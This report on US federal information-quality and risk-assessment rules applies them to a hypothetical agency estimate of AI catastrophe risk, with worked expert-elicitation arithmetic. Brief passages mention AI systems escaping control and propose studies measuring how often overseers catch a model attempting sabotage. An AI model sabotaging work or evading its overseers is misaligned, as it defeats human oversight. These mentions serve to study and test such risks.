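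If no exemption fits, the agency head can waive or postpone peer review for a "compelling rationale." OMB expected waivers to be rare and gave unavoidable legal deadlines as an example of such a rationale. If Congress ordered the hypothetical agency to publish its estimate within 90 days, the agency head could postpone the review, but the agency would have to conduct it as soon as practicable after publication.

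A separate provision in the Office of Management and Budget's 2002 guidelines lets agencies temporarily waive the information quality standards themselves in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to public health or homeland security, but only as far as their own guidelines allow. An agency would have trouble calling a threat imminent if its probability estimate covered most of a century.

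### How often agencies use the designations

NOAA Fisheries cites OMB's April 2004 estimates of about 1,200 pieces of influential scientific information a year across the government, and perhaps 12 to 24 highly influential assessments. On those numbers, only 1 or 2 percent of influential documents would be highly influential.

By June 2012, seven years after the Bulletin took effect, NOAA Fisheries had produced and listed only one highly influential assessment, a set of proposed noise exposure criteria for marine mammals. Other parts of NOAA had given the designation to a series of climate science reports prepared with other agencies. NOAA Fisheries told its staff to expect "very few, if any" highly influential assessments in a given year.

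Some agencies report no influential information, which the rules allow if it is true. DHS's *Information Quality Guidelines*, a web page archived in 2012, includes a statement from the department's Science and Technology Directorate that it did not then produce or sponsor the distribution of influential scientific information, so it had no peer review agenda to post. The same directorate, with FEMA, later gave RAND the assessment of global catastrophic risks. The statement is too old to show how DHS classified that assessment, but it shows that a large federal research office could place itself outside both tiers by declaring that it had no influential information.

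Readers cannot tell from government-wide counts whether such judgments are correct. OMB's *Information Quality Act of 2000*, a review of compliance data from 2003 to 2023, charts completed peer reviews by year and by agency, but combines the two tiers. It also counts only documents that agencies had designated, so it would omit an influential report that an agency failed to designate. OMB warns against drawing conclusions about trends because data collection methods changed over the period.

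It is thus plausible but unproven that agencies designate too few documents as influential. They have a reason to avoid designation, since it brings cost and delay, and the Act sets no penalty for leaving a document out. The Office of Management and Budget came close to saying this in 2019, when it wrote that only some agencies had robust peer review mechanisms even after the Bulletin, but it did not identify any influential document that an agency had failed to designate.

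The low numbers could also mean that agencies were following OMB's expectations. But those expectations do not match the wording of the narrative test very well, because "novel, controversial, or precedent-setting," taken literally, describes far more than two dozen government assessments a year. An agency could cite the small number of past designations as evidence that OMB meant the category only for exceptional cases, but it would be hard to argue that a federal estimate of the probability of human extinction is an ordinary case.

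## Making an expert-judgment estimate reproducible

If the hypothetical report is influential, the agency must meet OMB's reproducibility standard. Laboratories can repeat each other's tests, but it is much less clear what someone would have to repeat to reproduce a probability of AI catastrophe.

### What the standard requires

Paragraph V.3.b.ii of the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) 2002 guidelines requires an agency that disseminates influential information to be transparent enough about its data and methods for "qualified third parties" to reproduce the information. Paragraph V.10 defines the terms. OMB applies this requirement differently to original data and to analytic results.

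OMB does not require all original and supporting data, meaning what researchers collect, such as measurements or survey answers, to be reproducible. Each agency may decide, after consulting the relevant scientists, which types of data can practicably meet a reproducibility requirement, and it does not have to run a new experiment, test or sample before each publication. OMB gave two examples of data that the requirement might not suit. Repeating a clinical trial of an ineffective treatment may be unethical, and nobody can recreate the radiation exposures after the Chernobyl accident.

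Analytic results, which researchers calculate from the data, must generally be "capable of being substantially reproduced." This means that independent analysis of the same data by identical methods would give similar results, within an acceptable degree of imprecision. The agency must disclose the data, assumptions, analytic methods and statistical procedures it used, but it does not have to do the second analysis itself. OMB wrote that a result should meet the standard if the agency is sufficiently transparent about those four elements.

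OMB wrote that agencies should tolerate less imprecision as the information becomes more important. It set no numerical limit and left the details to agencies and the scientists they work with.

Some commenters had asked for a stricter test that would require other analyses to confirm a result. OMB considered this too stringent for analytic results. An agency's regulatory impact analysis is often the only formal analysis of its subject, so there may be nothing to confirm it with. A federal estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe would probably also lack other analyses to confirm it.

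### When a rule relies on older studies

In OMB's example, five older studies become influential when a later rule relies on them. OMB presumes the studies are objective because they passed independent peer review, but it still requires the rulemaking agency to check whether each study's results are reproducible. This separate check is needed because reviewers can find a study defensible without having the information they would need to repeat its analysis.

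The agency may still rely on a study that fails if it meets the transparency requirements and, where applicable, discloses robustness checks, which OMB designed mainly for confidential data. Otherwise the agency should leave the study out of its notice of proposed rulemaking.

Interviewers may not keep the records an agency would later need to support a rule. Suppose a university asked ten experts about AI catastrophe, published only the median, and deleted the individual answers to protect the experts' privacy. If an agency wanted to base a rule on that median two years later, nobody could recalculate it. The university could ask the experts again, but some would have changed their minds. An agency that might use an elicitation in a rule should therefore keep, from the start, the exact questions, each expert's answers and reasons, and the formula for combining the answers, even if it plans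 to publish the answers only as opinions.

### Three ways to combine ten answers

Suppose the agency recruits a new panel of ten experts, who put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50 percent. The ten answers are the original data, and the single figure the agency calculates from them is the analytic result.

The *median* is the midpoint of the ranked answers. With ten answers, it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth:

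(2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 percent

The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by their number:

(0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 50) / 10 = 99.6 / 10, or about 10 percent

For the *geometric mean of odds*, the agency first converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), so that 20 percent becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and 50 percent becomes 1. It then multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root:

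(0.001001 × 0.005025 × 0.010101 × 0.010101 × 0.020408 × 0.052632 × 0.111111 × 0.111111 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0333

Finally, it converts the result back into a probability:

0.0333 / (1 + 0.0333) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percent

Anyone who has the ten answers and the formulas can reproduce all three figures exactly, yet the mean is about three times as high as the other two. That difference could determine whether the rule looks worthwhile. The earlier assumptions were a $100 trillion loss, benefits spread over 75 years and testing costs of $600 million a year. If testing removes one-hundredth of the risk, the benefits are about $1.3 billion a year using the mean, more than twice the cost. They are about $470 million using the median and about $430 million using the geometric mean of odds, both less than the cost.

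The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote in 2002 that letting the public see how much a result depends on the agency's choices was a more important benefit of transparency than finding errors. In its 2019 memorandum, OMB again described the standard as serving third parties who want to test how sensitive an agency's analysis is.

There are reasonable arguments for each formula. The mean is right if the agency thinks each expert is equally likely to have the correct probability, and it fits naturally into an expected-benefit calculation. But it depends heavily on the highest answers. The expert who said 50 percent contributes half the total. If she had said 5 percent, the mean would have fallen to about 5.5 percent, while the median would have stayed at 3.5 percent.

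The geometric mean of odds is useful when experts learn something new, because if a discovery doubled every expert's odds, the combined odds would double too. This is not generally true of the mean. However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to low answers. If the expert who said 0.1 percent had said one in a million, the combined figure would have halved to 1.6 percent, and a single answer of zero would have made it zero.

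The median resists extreme answers at both ends, but for the same reason it ignores how worried the most worried experts are.

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), a staff document that does not set official policy, advises analysts to decide case by case whether to combine experts' answers. It advises those who do to explain why and how, show each expert's answers alongside the combined result, and test whether other methods would change that result. The task force warned that a method chosen for "arbitrary, subjective reasons" is sure to attract criticism. The hypothetical agency could reduce that risk by choosing its formula before it sees any answers. Otherwise, a company could accuse it of picking the mean because only the mean justified the rule.

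### Repeating the arithmetic or repeating the elicitation

An AI company that opposed the rule would probably accept the arithmetic but ask whether ten other experts would have given a similar answer. If not, the company could argue that the agency had made only the arithmetic reproducible.

The agency could reply that paragraph V.10 requires only a new analysis of the same data by identical methods. On that reading, the ten answers are the data, and an outsider who recalculates the median has done everything the definition describes. A second panel would be a new sample, and OMB expressly does not require new samples before each publication. Its first version, of September 2001, said even more clearly that reproducibility does not mean that anyone must be able to replicate the data through new experiments, samples or tests. Requiring a second panel to agree would also come close to the confirmation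 standard that OMB rejected.

The same 2001 document could support the company's position. In it, OMB said it expected qualified people who used "the same or a similar methodology" to reach similar findings, and in 2002 it told agencies to consult that explanation along with the new one. The company would argue that a similar methodology, for an elicitation, means asking similar experts the same questions. It could add that the sliding scale for imprecision has almost no purpose if the standard covers only arithmetic, because the median of ten numbers is either right or wrong.

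The company's better argument is that an expert's answer isn't raw data in the way a thermometer reading is, because an expert who answers 10 percent has already done an analysis in her head, with her own evidence and assumptions. If the agency treats her answer as raw data, outsiders can check how it averaged ten numbers but not how anyone estimated the risk. OMB also left some room for a stricter approach to data. It rejected confirmation for analytic results but encouraged agencies to consider it, at least in some cases, when assessing original data. An agency can repeat an elicitation, unlike the Chernobyl exposures, although in a small field many of the new experts would have read the first panel's report.

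The agency probably has the better case on the meaning of "reproducible." OMB's 2001 explanation accompanied a rule that required only reanalysis with the same models, and the 2002 definition refers to "identical methods." The sliding scale also has some use under the agency's reading, because random simulations give slightly different results each time they are run. The agency can partly answer the point about hidden analysis by publishing each expert's reasons. Outsiders could not rerun an expert's judgment, but they could see which assumptions it depended on and decide whether they agreed.

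Even if the agency won this argument, the objectivity standard would separately require the figure to be accurate and reliable before the agency could publish it. If the agency presents 3.5 percent as its own estimate and not just as a summary of ten answers, a large difference between this panel's figure and another panel's would suggest that the estimate is unreliable.

The panel from the earlier sections, whose answers were 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 50 percent, can serve as a second attempt. The two invented panels have the same lowest and highest answers and still give different results:

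| Method | Panel in this section | Earlier panel |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 4.2% |

Real panels could easily differ by more. The agency could get a median anywhere from 1.5 to 7.5 percent by replacing one member of this section's panel. Whether 3.5 and 5 percent are "similar" depends on how the estimate is used. Both support a statement that the typical expert sees a risk of a few percent, but a rule's benefits could exceed its costs at one figure and not at the other.

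Accuracy is harder to show than reliability because nobody can compare the estimate with the outcome in time. That alone cannot disqualify the estimate, or no agency could publish a long-range projection. The agency can instead show that it used sound methods, as OMB's definition also requires, and that those methods have worked on questions with known answers.

Publishing the questions and selection procedure would also make the agency's figure easier to attack. Peer-reviewed information is presumed objective, but a challenger can rebut that presumption with a "persuasive showing." An AI company could use the same procedure to recruit ten other qualified experts, ask them the same questions, and report a median of 0.2 percent. Even if OMB doesn't require the agency to repeat its elicitation, the agency should expect someone else to do so, and it may want to convene a second panel itself.

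### EPA's elicitation on fine particles

The federal precedent with the most detailed public record is an EPA study of how many deaths fine particles in the air (PM2.5) cause. EPA needed the answer because avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 percent of the monetary benefits in its two major analyses of the Clean Air Act. In 2002 the National Research Council recommended formal elicitation of expert judgment where data are limited or conflicting. EPA hired the consulting firm Industrial Economics, whose final report was *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006). OMB analysts worked on the project team, which suggests that OMB did not consider elicitation incompatible with its own guidelines.

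The team chose 12 experts through a two-part process in which other scientists nominated candidates. Eight were epidemiologists, three were toxicologists and one was a physician. The team spent more than a year developing the questions, tested them on EPA scientists, and discussed the evidence and the questions with the experts at a workshop. It then interviewed each expert for about eight hours. The main question was how much annual adult deaths in the United States would fall if the average concentration of fine particles fell by one microgram per cubic meter. Each expert gave a median and four other points on a probability distribution, which they could see on a screen and adjust during the interview.

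The team then held a second workshop, where it showed the experts everyone's answers without names. The experts could revise their answers privately if they gave detailed reasons, but the team did not push for consensus. Four made changes, and only one changed the numbers in his distribution.

Industrial Economics reported medians from 0.7 to 1.6 percent. Ten of the 12 experts put the probability that fine particles cause premature death at 90 percent or more, and the other two put it at 70 and 35 percent. The report names the experts but labels their distributions only by letter, so readers can reanalyze the answers without knowing who gave them. In a simplified benefits analysis, no single expert changed the combined distribution by more than 8 percent in either direction. By comparison, removing the expert who said 50 percent would cut the invented AI panel's mean by about 45 percent.

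EPA's work also offers a rough test of what happens when an agency repeats an elicitation. Industrial Economics had first run a pilot with five experts, described in *An Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2004). According to the summary that EPA later reprinted, the pilot experts' medians ranged from about zero to 0.7 percent. The pilot asked about non-accidental deaths and the later study about all deaths, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the ranges overlap only at 0.7 percent, the highest median in the pilot and the lowest in the later study.

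Industrial Economics attributed the increase mainly to new research published between the two studies, but acknowledged that the choice of experts may have contributed. *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) summarizes comments on the later study from six outside reviewers. One of them, David Stieb, raised the same possibility after noticing that the new panel's judgments covered a narrower range. Nobody could completely separate the two explanations, because both the evidence and the panel had changed. The hypothetical agency could avoid this problem by questioning two panels at the same time.

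All six reviewers thought the elicitation was of high quality, but two of them, Douglas Crawford-Brown and Warner North, wanted the panel to include experts who were more skeptical that fine particles cause deaths. Crawford-Brown also thought that subjective judgment should not be the only basis for describing uncertainty. That criticism would apply more strongly to the AI report, which relies only on the judgment of its ten experts.

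The reviewers also disagreed about a choice that an AI elicitation would face. Seven of the experts had assumed in their estimates that fine particles cause deaths, while five had included their doubts about causation. Mansfield and Patil report that Stieb wanted the two judgments kept separate, whereas another reviewer, John Evans, preferred to combine them. In the AI case, one expert might put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent if companies build systems more capable than people, and the chance that they will at 50 percent. If she considers no other route to catastrophe plausible, her overall estimate is 10 percent. If an agency averaged her 20 percent with other experts' overall estimates, the result would have no clear meaning, even though others could reproduce it.

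EPA gave the elicitation a much smaller role than the hypothetical agency wants to give its estimate. In a cover note, EPA stated that the findings were intended solely to describe uncertainty in its benefits analyses. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that EPA left the benefit estimates out of the executive summary of its draft analysis of the 2006 particle standards because it considered them too uncertain. *Air Quality* (Esworthy and McCarthy, 2007) reports that EPA estimated the final standards would prevent 1,200 to 13,000 premature deaths each year. EPA used several approaches to reach that range, so the experts were not its only source. The standards did not legally depend on the estimate, because the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets them.

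The largest difference is that EPA's experts had a measured effect and disagreed about how to adjust it, while experts on AI catastrophe have no measured effect to adjust. EPA's experts were interpreting studies that had followed large groups of people for years and recorded who died. Most of their estimates drew on two such groups, from the Harvard Six Cities study and the American Cancer Society study. OMB cites an independent reanalysis of both as an example of how outsiders can reproduce results.

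### Seismic hazard at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators had a more serious problem with panels that disagreed. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, separately used experts to estimate earthquake hazards at plants in the central and eastern United States. Their median estimates were fairly close, but Livermore's means were much higher at many sites, partly because of one expert's views on how strongly the ground would shake. The hypothetical AI panel has the same weakness, because its mean depends heavily on one answer.

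The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Energy Department and the Institute asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out what had gone wrong. The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that many of the differences came from how the two groups had run their studies. It proposed a standard procedure, now also called SSHAC.

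The procedure has four levels, and the higher levels are for hazards that are more complex, contested or important. At Level 1, a small technical team reviews the literature and makes the judgments itself. At Level 2, the team also contacts outside experts, and at Level 3 it brings them together in workshops. At Level 4, a panel of experts makes the judgments, and a facilitator challenges their reasoning and combines their assessments. Experts may argue for their own theories at a workshop, but they must evaluate every credible theory when they make their assessments. Peer reviewers follow the work from the beginning, so they can object to a method before the team uses it.

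The Energy Department used this kind of process at Yucca Mountain. Six teams of three experts assessed where earthquakes might start and how large and frequent they might be, and seven other experts assessed how the ground would move.

SSHAC wanted a study to represent the center, body and range of the views that the informed technical community would hold if all its members had done the work. A second competent team should therefore reach a similar distribution. This is closer to the AI company's reading of reproducibility than to the agency's, although SSHAC is a procedure for particular studies and does not change OMB's definition. A SSHAC study of AI catastrophe would also report the range of the ten answers, from 0.1 to 50 percent, and explain what produced it, rather than reduce them to 3.5 percent.

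Much of the procedure would transfer, including the workshops, the separate roles and the early peer review, but an AI panel would lack the same kind of evidence. Seismologists also have to estimate events beyond the historical record, such as ground shaking expected less than once in 10,000 years, but they can build the estimate from parts they can check against catalogs of smaller earthquakes, recordings of ground motion and geological traces of ancient ruptures. Although an AI panel could divide catastrophe into steps too, such as whether companies build a dangerous system, whether it escapes control and whether people can stop it, the panel would have no comparable record of how often the last steps follow from the earlier ones. The informed technical community is also harder to define, since people who build AI systems are not necessarily experts on how societies collapse.

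### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes a way to decide which experts deserve more weight. Analysts ask each expert questions whose answers the analysts know, or will soon know, but the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should have a 90 percent chance of containing the true answer. Analysts then score the expert's calibration, meaning how well the true answers match the stated probabilities.

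Suppose two experts each answer ten such questions. A well-calibrated expert should find about 5 percent of the true answers below her range, 45 percent between the bottom of the range and her median, 45 percent between her median and the top, and 5 percent above it. For expert A, the true answers fall into these four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times. For expert B, they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so six of the ten lie outside her range. Cooke measures the mismatch as

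2*n* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

where *n* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers in each interval, and *p* is the share that should be there. The result is about 1.5 for A and 15 for B. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. On the usual chi-squared approximation, it is about 0.68 for A and 0.002 for B.

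Analysts multiply this calibration score by a second score that rewards narrower ranges, so an expert cannot do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. If A and B had equally narrow ranges, A would get several hundred times as much weight as B. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

Federal researchers have used the method on public health questions. In *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water* (2021), published in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's journal, Beshearse, Bruce and colleagues applied it to 48 experts' judgments about how people catch various diseases. Other researchers have tried it on deaths from fine particles, the subject of EPA's elicitation, and found that weighting the experts equally performed acceptably but weighting them by their scores did better.

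Cooke's method would help the hypothetical agency with both parts of OMB's test. An outsider could recalculate the weights from the experts' recorded answers, so the combined figure would be reproducible. The agency would also have some evidence of accuracy and a reason for its weights other than its own preference. Suppose only the experts who said 1, 5 and 10 percent passed the cutoff, and their weights were equal. The combined figure would be about 5.3 percent instead of 10, and the agency could show critics why it had discounted the expert who said 50.

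Suitable questions for testing the experts are hard to find. A panel on food poisoning can be tested on other outbreaks, which resemble what the analysts want to know about. A panel on AI could predict how the next models will score on a test, or how many security incidents companies will report in six months. The results would show which experts understand current systems and know the limits of their knowledge, but not which experts can judge whether a failure would grow into a catastrophe. An expert could be excellent at predicting test scores and have no particular skill at estimating the risk of human extinction, and the agency would have no known answers against which to check that skill.

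## Presenting the risk: drinking-water principles and the withdrawn 2006 bulletin

If an agency publishes ten answers and its formula, outsiders can repeat the calculation. The agency must also tell readers who bears the risk, how far the figure could be wrong and what evidence points the other way. OMB adapted these requirements from the Safe Drinking Water Act.

### From drinking water to every agency

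In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act, under which EPA limits contaminants in public water supplies. The amendments included two instructions on science, now at 42 U.S.C. 300g-1(b)(3)(A) and (B).

To the degree that EPA bases an action on science, subparagraph (A) requires it to use "the best available, peer-reviewed science." EPA must also use data gathered by accepted methods or the best ones available, provided those methods are reliable enough for the decision.

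Subparagraph (B) covers presentation. In a public document that supports a regulation, EPA must specify, to the extent practicable:

- each population that an estimate of risk addresses;
- the expected risk or central estimate of risk for those populations;
- each appropriate upper-bound or lower-bound estimate;
- each significant uncertainty, and the studies that would help to resolve it;
- the peer-reviewed studies it knows of that support, are directly relevant to or fail to support an estimate, and how it reconciled inconsistent data.

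Congress wrote these instructions for one agency and one kind of hazard. In 2002, at the suggestion of several commenters, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) extended them to every agency covered by its guidelines. Under paragraph V.3.b.ii.C, agencies are to "either adopt or adapt" both subparagraphs when they analyze risks to human health, safety or the environment. OMB replaced the law's references to public health effects with more general references to risk, and included the word "adapt" so that agencies could fit the principles to different types of risk assessment.

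An estimate of AI catastrophe is an analysis of a risk to human health and safety, but it is unclear whether the paragraph applies to every such analysis. OMB placed it under a provision on influential information, which suggests that it is limited to such information, but its wording covers any risk analysis that an agency disseminates. The hypothetical report is influential, so it would have to follow the principles on either reading.

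Susan Dudley, who headed OIRA after Graham, and Sharon Hays of the White House science office wrote *Updated Principles for Risk Analysis* (2007). It lists NASA and the Departments of Transportation, Labor, and Health and Human Services as examples of agencies that had adopted or adapted the principles in their own guidelines.

NASA's practice shows why agencies might want that latitude. According to the National Research Council's *Standards for Risk Assessment* (2007), NASA sets limits on chemicals in spacecraft at levels it thinks will protect astronauts. It explains how it derived each limit and discusses the uncertainties, but it reports no central estimate or range, partly because engineers wanted a single number to design to. For accident probabilities, however, NASA requires analysts to tell decision makers the overall uncertainty in the results and its critical sources. An estimate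 of AI catastrophe is more like an accident probability than a chemical limit, so the hypothetical agency would have trouble justifying an adaptation that left out the range.

### The five items for the hypothetical report

The panel from the previous section gave ten answers between 0.1 and 50 percent, with a median of 3.5 percent and a mean of about 10 percent. The agency could fill in the five items like this:

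| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Population | Everyone alive at any time through 2100, including people not yet born |
| Central estimate | 3.5 percent (median), with the mean of 10 percent alongside |
| Bounds | 0.1 and 50 percent, the lowest and highest answers |
| Uncertainties and studies | Whether companies will build systems they cannot control, and whether people could stop one; tests of monitoring methods and a second panel |
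| Studies for and against | Peer-reviewed surveys of AI researchers, published criticism of them, and an explanation of why their results differ |

For the first entry, the agency would need separate estimates for different death tolls before it could tell readers what the probability of catastrophe means for them. It defined catastrophe as very large loss of life *or* extinction, and the two imply very different risks for any one person. Suppose the world has 8 billion people and the probability of catastrophe is 3.5 percent. If the catastrophe kills everyone, each person's risk of dying in it is 3.5 percent, or about 1 in 29. If it kills 10 million people at random, each person's risk is about 1 in 23,000.

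The bounds are harder to get right. Readers used to opinion polls may take "0.1 to 50 percent" for a statistical interval, when it only shows the lowest and highest answers from individual experts. A poll's margin of error shrinks as the pollster interviews more people, but adding an eleventh expert could only widen this range or leave it unchanged.

The agency could calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean by treating the experts as a random sample. For these ten answers, the interval runs from about −1 to 21 percent, which includes impossible negative probabilities. A method that avoided negative values would still describe only what a larger panel might say on average. The agency would do better to ask each expert for a range as well as a single answer. If the expert who said 2 percent also gave a range of 0.2 to 15 percent, readers could separate her uncertainty from her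 disagreement with the other nine.

Few studies could settle the fourth item, although the statute requires only that they "assist in resolving" an uncertainty. Researchers could have an AI model attempt sabotage in a controlled setting and measure how often its overseers notice. If the overseers caught nearly every attempt, some experts would probably lower their estimates. No experiment could show whether a system that had escaped control would kill 10 million people. The agency can comply by listing the sabotage study and stating that it knows of no study that would resolve whether an escaped system would kill that many.

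The last item requires the agency to report evidence against its own figure. Suppose one peer-reviewed survey of AI researchers found a median of 5 percent and another found 0.5 percent. The agency would have to cite both and explain the gap, perhaps by noting that the second survey asked only about extinction. The item covers only peer-reviewed studies, so the agency could comply without mentioning the test results that AI companies publish themselves, but omitting them would be unwise because subparagraph (A) separately calls for the best available science and allows data from the best available methods.

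### What the 2006 bulletin would have required

OMB tried to go much further four years later. On January 9, 2006, it released a draft bulletin on risk assessment (OMB 2006) and asked the National Academy of Sciences to review it. The draft had a 22-page preamble and, by the National Academies' count, three and a half pages of bulletin.

OMB's *Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2006) defined a risk assessment as a document that assembles and synthesizes scientific information to determine whether a hazard exists or how large a risk might be. The preamble covers more than chemicals. It also discusses nuclear meltdowns and bridge failures, which are too rare for analysts to calculate the risk from historical data alone. The hypothetical report would easily have fit the definition.

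The bulletin would have required every assessment to state its purpose and scope, neither minimize nor exaggerate the risk, and test reasonable alternatives to its critical assumptions. If an agency gave numbers, it would have had to include a range of plausible estimates. The executive summary would have had to compare the risk with others familiar to readers. An assessment supporting a regulation would also have had to compare the existing risk with the risk under each policy option.

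OMB proposed nine further standards for influential assessments. Each would have had to:

1. be capable of being substantially reproduced;
2. compare its results with those of other qualified scientific organizations;
3. highlight central, high-end and low-end estimates when the risk is uncertain;
4. describe how much the results depend on the choice of model and how plausible each model is, with a sensitivity analysis and a probability distribution where feasible;
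5. show how the choice of studies, or of the effects they measured, changes the results;
6. show how the risk varies among groups of people, over time or between places, as far as feasible;
7. justify which health effects it treats as adverse;
8. discuss the difficulty, cost and duration of research that could resolve the main uncertainties;
9. respond to significant comments on the draft and explain why the agency rejected any of them.

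The third standard would have prevented the hypothetical agency from publishing 3.5 percent as its only estimate. OMB explained in the preamble that a single estimate of an uncertain risk is misleading and "provides a false sense of precision." It also discouraged agencies from highlighting only the high end or only the low end of the range.

OMB said a central estimate could be the mean of a distribution, an average of several estimates weighted by their plausibility, or whatever estimate the agency judged most representative. It suggested that when analysts were unsure which model was right, "formal probability assessments supplied by qualified experts" could help them reach a central estimate, and it cited Cooke's book among its sources. OMB therefore accepted expert probabilities as a legitimate tool in the strictest risk assessment standards it ever proposed for the whole government.

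OMB also wanted agencies to disclose how fast the evidence was changing and how likely it was to be significantly different within months or years. That would matter a great deal for AI, since experts interviewed before the release of a much more capable model might give different answers afterward.

Each assessment would have included a certification that it complied with the bulletin. An agency could have departed from one of the nine standards if it explained why, and the agency head could have waived any requirement for a compelling reason.

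### The case for uniform standards and the case against

OMB argued that risk assessments are often used outside the agency that writes them. Another agency may use an assessment for a different decision, and legislators, courts, state governments and international bodies may rely on it too. These readers may not know how the agency usually estimates risk. If one agency publishes a worst case and another publishes an average, a reader who compares them may conclude that the first hazard is larger when only the method differs. Common minimum standards would make that mistake less likely.

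OMB also needed central estimates for the analyses it reviews, because a cost-benefit calculation that multiplies a worst-case probability by the harm will overstate the expected benefit of regulation. In its *Public Comment Regarding Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2006), the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, welcomed the emphasis on central estimates over worst-case scenarios and the requirements for transparency and peer review. But it warned that the bulletin might have limited value.

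Critics thought OMB wanted to apply the same rules to unlike assessments. The consumer group Public Citizen pointed out in *Experts Agree That White House Proposal on Risk Assessment Is Deeply Flawed* that NASA's assessments of a space shuttle flight are quite different from assessments of the risk of dying from exposure to a hazardous waste site. It argued that agencies already followed general principles and wrote their own technical guidelines for the risks they dealt with.

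The Center for Effective Government's *Criticism of Draft Risk Assessment Bulletin May Delay Implementation* focused on vulnerable people. Many decisions require an estimate of an individual's worst-case risk, and the Center argued that emphasizing the expected risk could obscure it. Some laws also require agencies to consider the worst case. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a hazardous waste law, requires EPA to consider the people with the highest exposure.

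Risk analyst James Hammitt also raised a practical objection, reported in Government Executive's *OMB seeks feedback on risk assessment guidelines* (2006). He said agencies could find it difficult to describe the uncertainty of each estimate for rare toxic chemicals, because analysts often have to extrapolate from animal tests. The hypothetical agency would find this harder, because it has no animal tests to extrapolate from.

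OMB had anticipated some of this. It wrote that "a rule of reason should prevail" and let agencies explain why a standard did not suit a particular assessment. But the more agencies used these exceptions, the less uniform their assessments would have been, and uniformity was the main reason for a government-wide bulletin.

### The National Research Council's review

The National Research Council, which carried out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, released its review, *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin*, in January 2007. The committee supported the goal of better risk assessments. It also agreed with OMB that single estimates can mislead and that assessments with larger potential effects deserve more scrutiny. It objected mainly to the standards OMB had written to achieve those aims.

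One problem was the division into two tiers. The National Research Council noted that an agency may not know at the outset whether an assessment will be influential. If it finds out near the end, it may have to redo work to meet the additional standards, which delays action. The committee also thought any single dividing line would be arbitrary because risk assessments fall along a continuum of importance.

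The committee found several of OMB's key terms too vague to apply. OMB required a range of "plausible" estimates without saying how to find its ends, so it was unclear whether an agency should use the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of people's exposure or some other range. OMB also blurred the difference between variability and uncertainty. More data can reduce uncertainty about people's average body weight, but can only describe the variation from person to person better, not reduce it. A central estimate taken from a mixture of the two has no clear meaning.

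The committee thought OMB's description of adverse health effects was too narrow. It implied an illness that a doctor could detect, whereas public health agencies try to act earlier. The committee gave the example of perchlorate, a chemical that stops the thyroid from taking up iodide. An earlier Council committee had recommended basing the risk assessment on that blocked uptake, although it is not itself harmful, because scientists can measure it reliably and it precedes all of perchlorate's effects on the thyroid.

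The committee judged that the requirements for describing uncertainty were at the edge of the state of the art and not feasible in practice. The Council's own recent assessments of perchlorate, arsenic and methylmercury had discussed uncertainty only in words. The committee also objected that OMB wanted assessors to compare policy options, which would mix the scientific question of how large a risk is with the political and economic question of what to do about it.

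OMB's evidence that agencies needed these standards may have been the weakest part of its case. The committee approved of several standards, including reproducibility, a clear statement of scope and an executive summary with the main findings, but each time it noted that OMB had not established that agencies were failing to meet that standard.

The committee concluded that OMB should not issue the standards and that each agency should develop its own technical guidance. It wrote that the standards needed major changes, that OMB had given no clear rationale for choosing them, and that federal agencies use risk assessment in too many different ways for one set of standards. Copeland reports in *OMB and Risk Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service study, that the committee called the bulletin "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that OMB withdraw it.

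### What survived in the 2007 memorandum

OMB put the bulletin on hold that month and dropped it in September. "We are following the NAS recommendations," Dudley said, according to Insurance Journal (2007). In its place, she and Hays issued memorandum M-07-24 on September 19, which restated principles from 1995 and added commentary from later laws and expert reports.

Dudley and Hays kept much of the bulletin's advice. They repeated the five drinking-water items and the warning that a single estimate may give a false sense of precision. They told agencies to state their assumptions, give a clear reason for relying on one study over others, and make influential analyses reproducible. They wrote that useful quantitative estimates are "particularly important" when an analysis is influential.

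They left out the nine-part list for influential assessments, the certification, and the claim that "central" and "expected" mean the same thing. They described the principles as goals and asked agencies to work them into their own guidelines.

One of the 1995 principles gives the hypothetical agency more discretion than the bulletin would have. The bulletin called for numbers "whenever possible," while the memorandum calls for both qualitative and quantitative descriptions of risk, "consistent with available data." An agency that considered its ten answers too weak to support a number could cite that phrase. The memorandum also lets agencies group risks into broad categories, such as high, moderate and low, when they set priorities. The hypothetical agency could rank AI catastrophe as a high priority without publishing a percentage, but it would then have no probability for its cost-benefit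 analysis.

Copeland describes the reaction to the memorandum as generally positive, but some critics thought OMB had retreated less than it claimed. McKinnon (2007) reported in *White House Drops Effort to Standardize Agency Risk Assessments* that the administration might have made it somewhat easier for businesses and the White House to question agencies' assessments. This is plausible because a company can quote a principle in its comments on a rule even if no court will enforce it.

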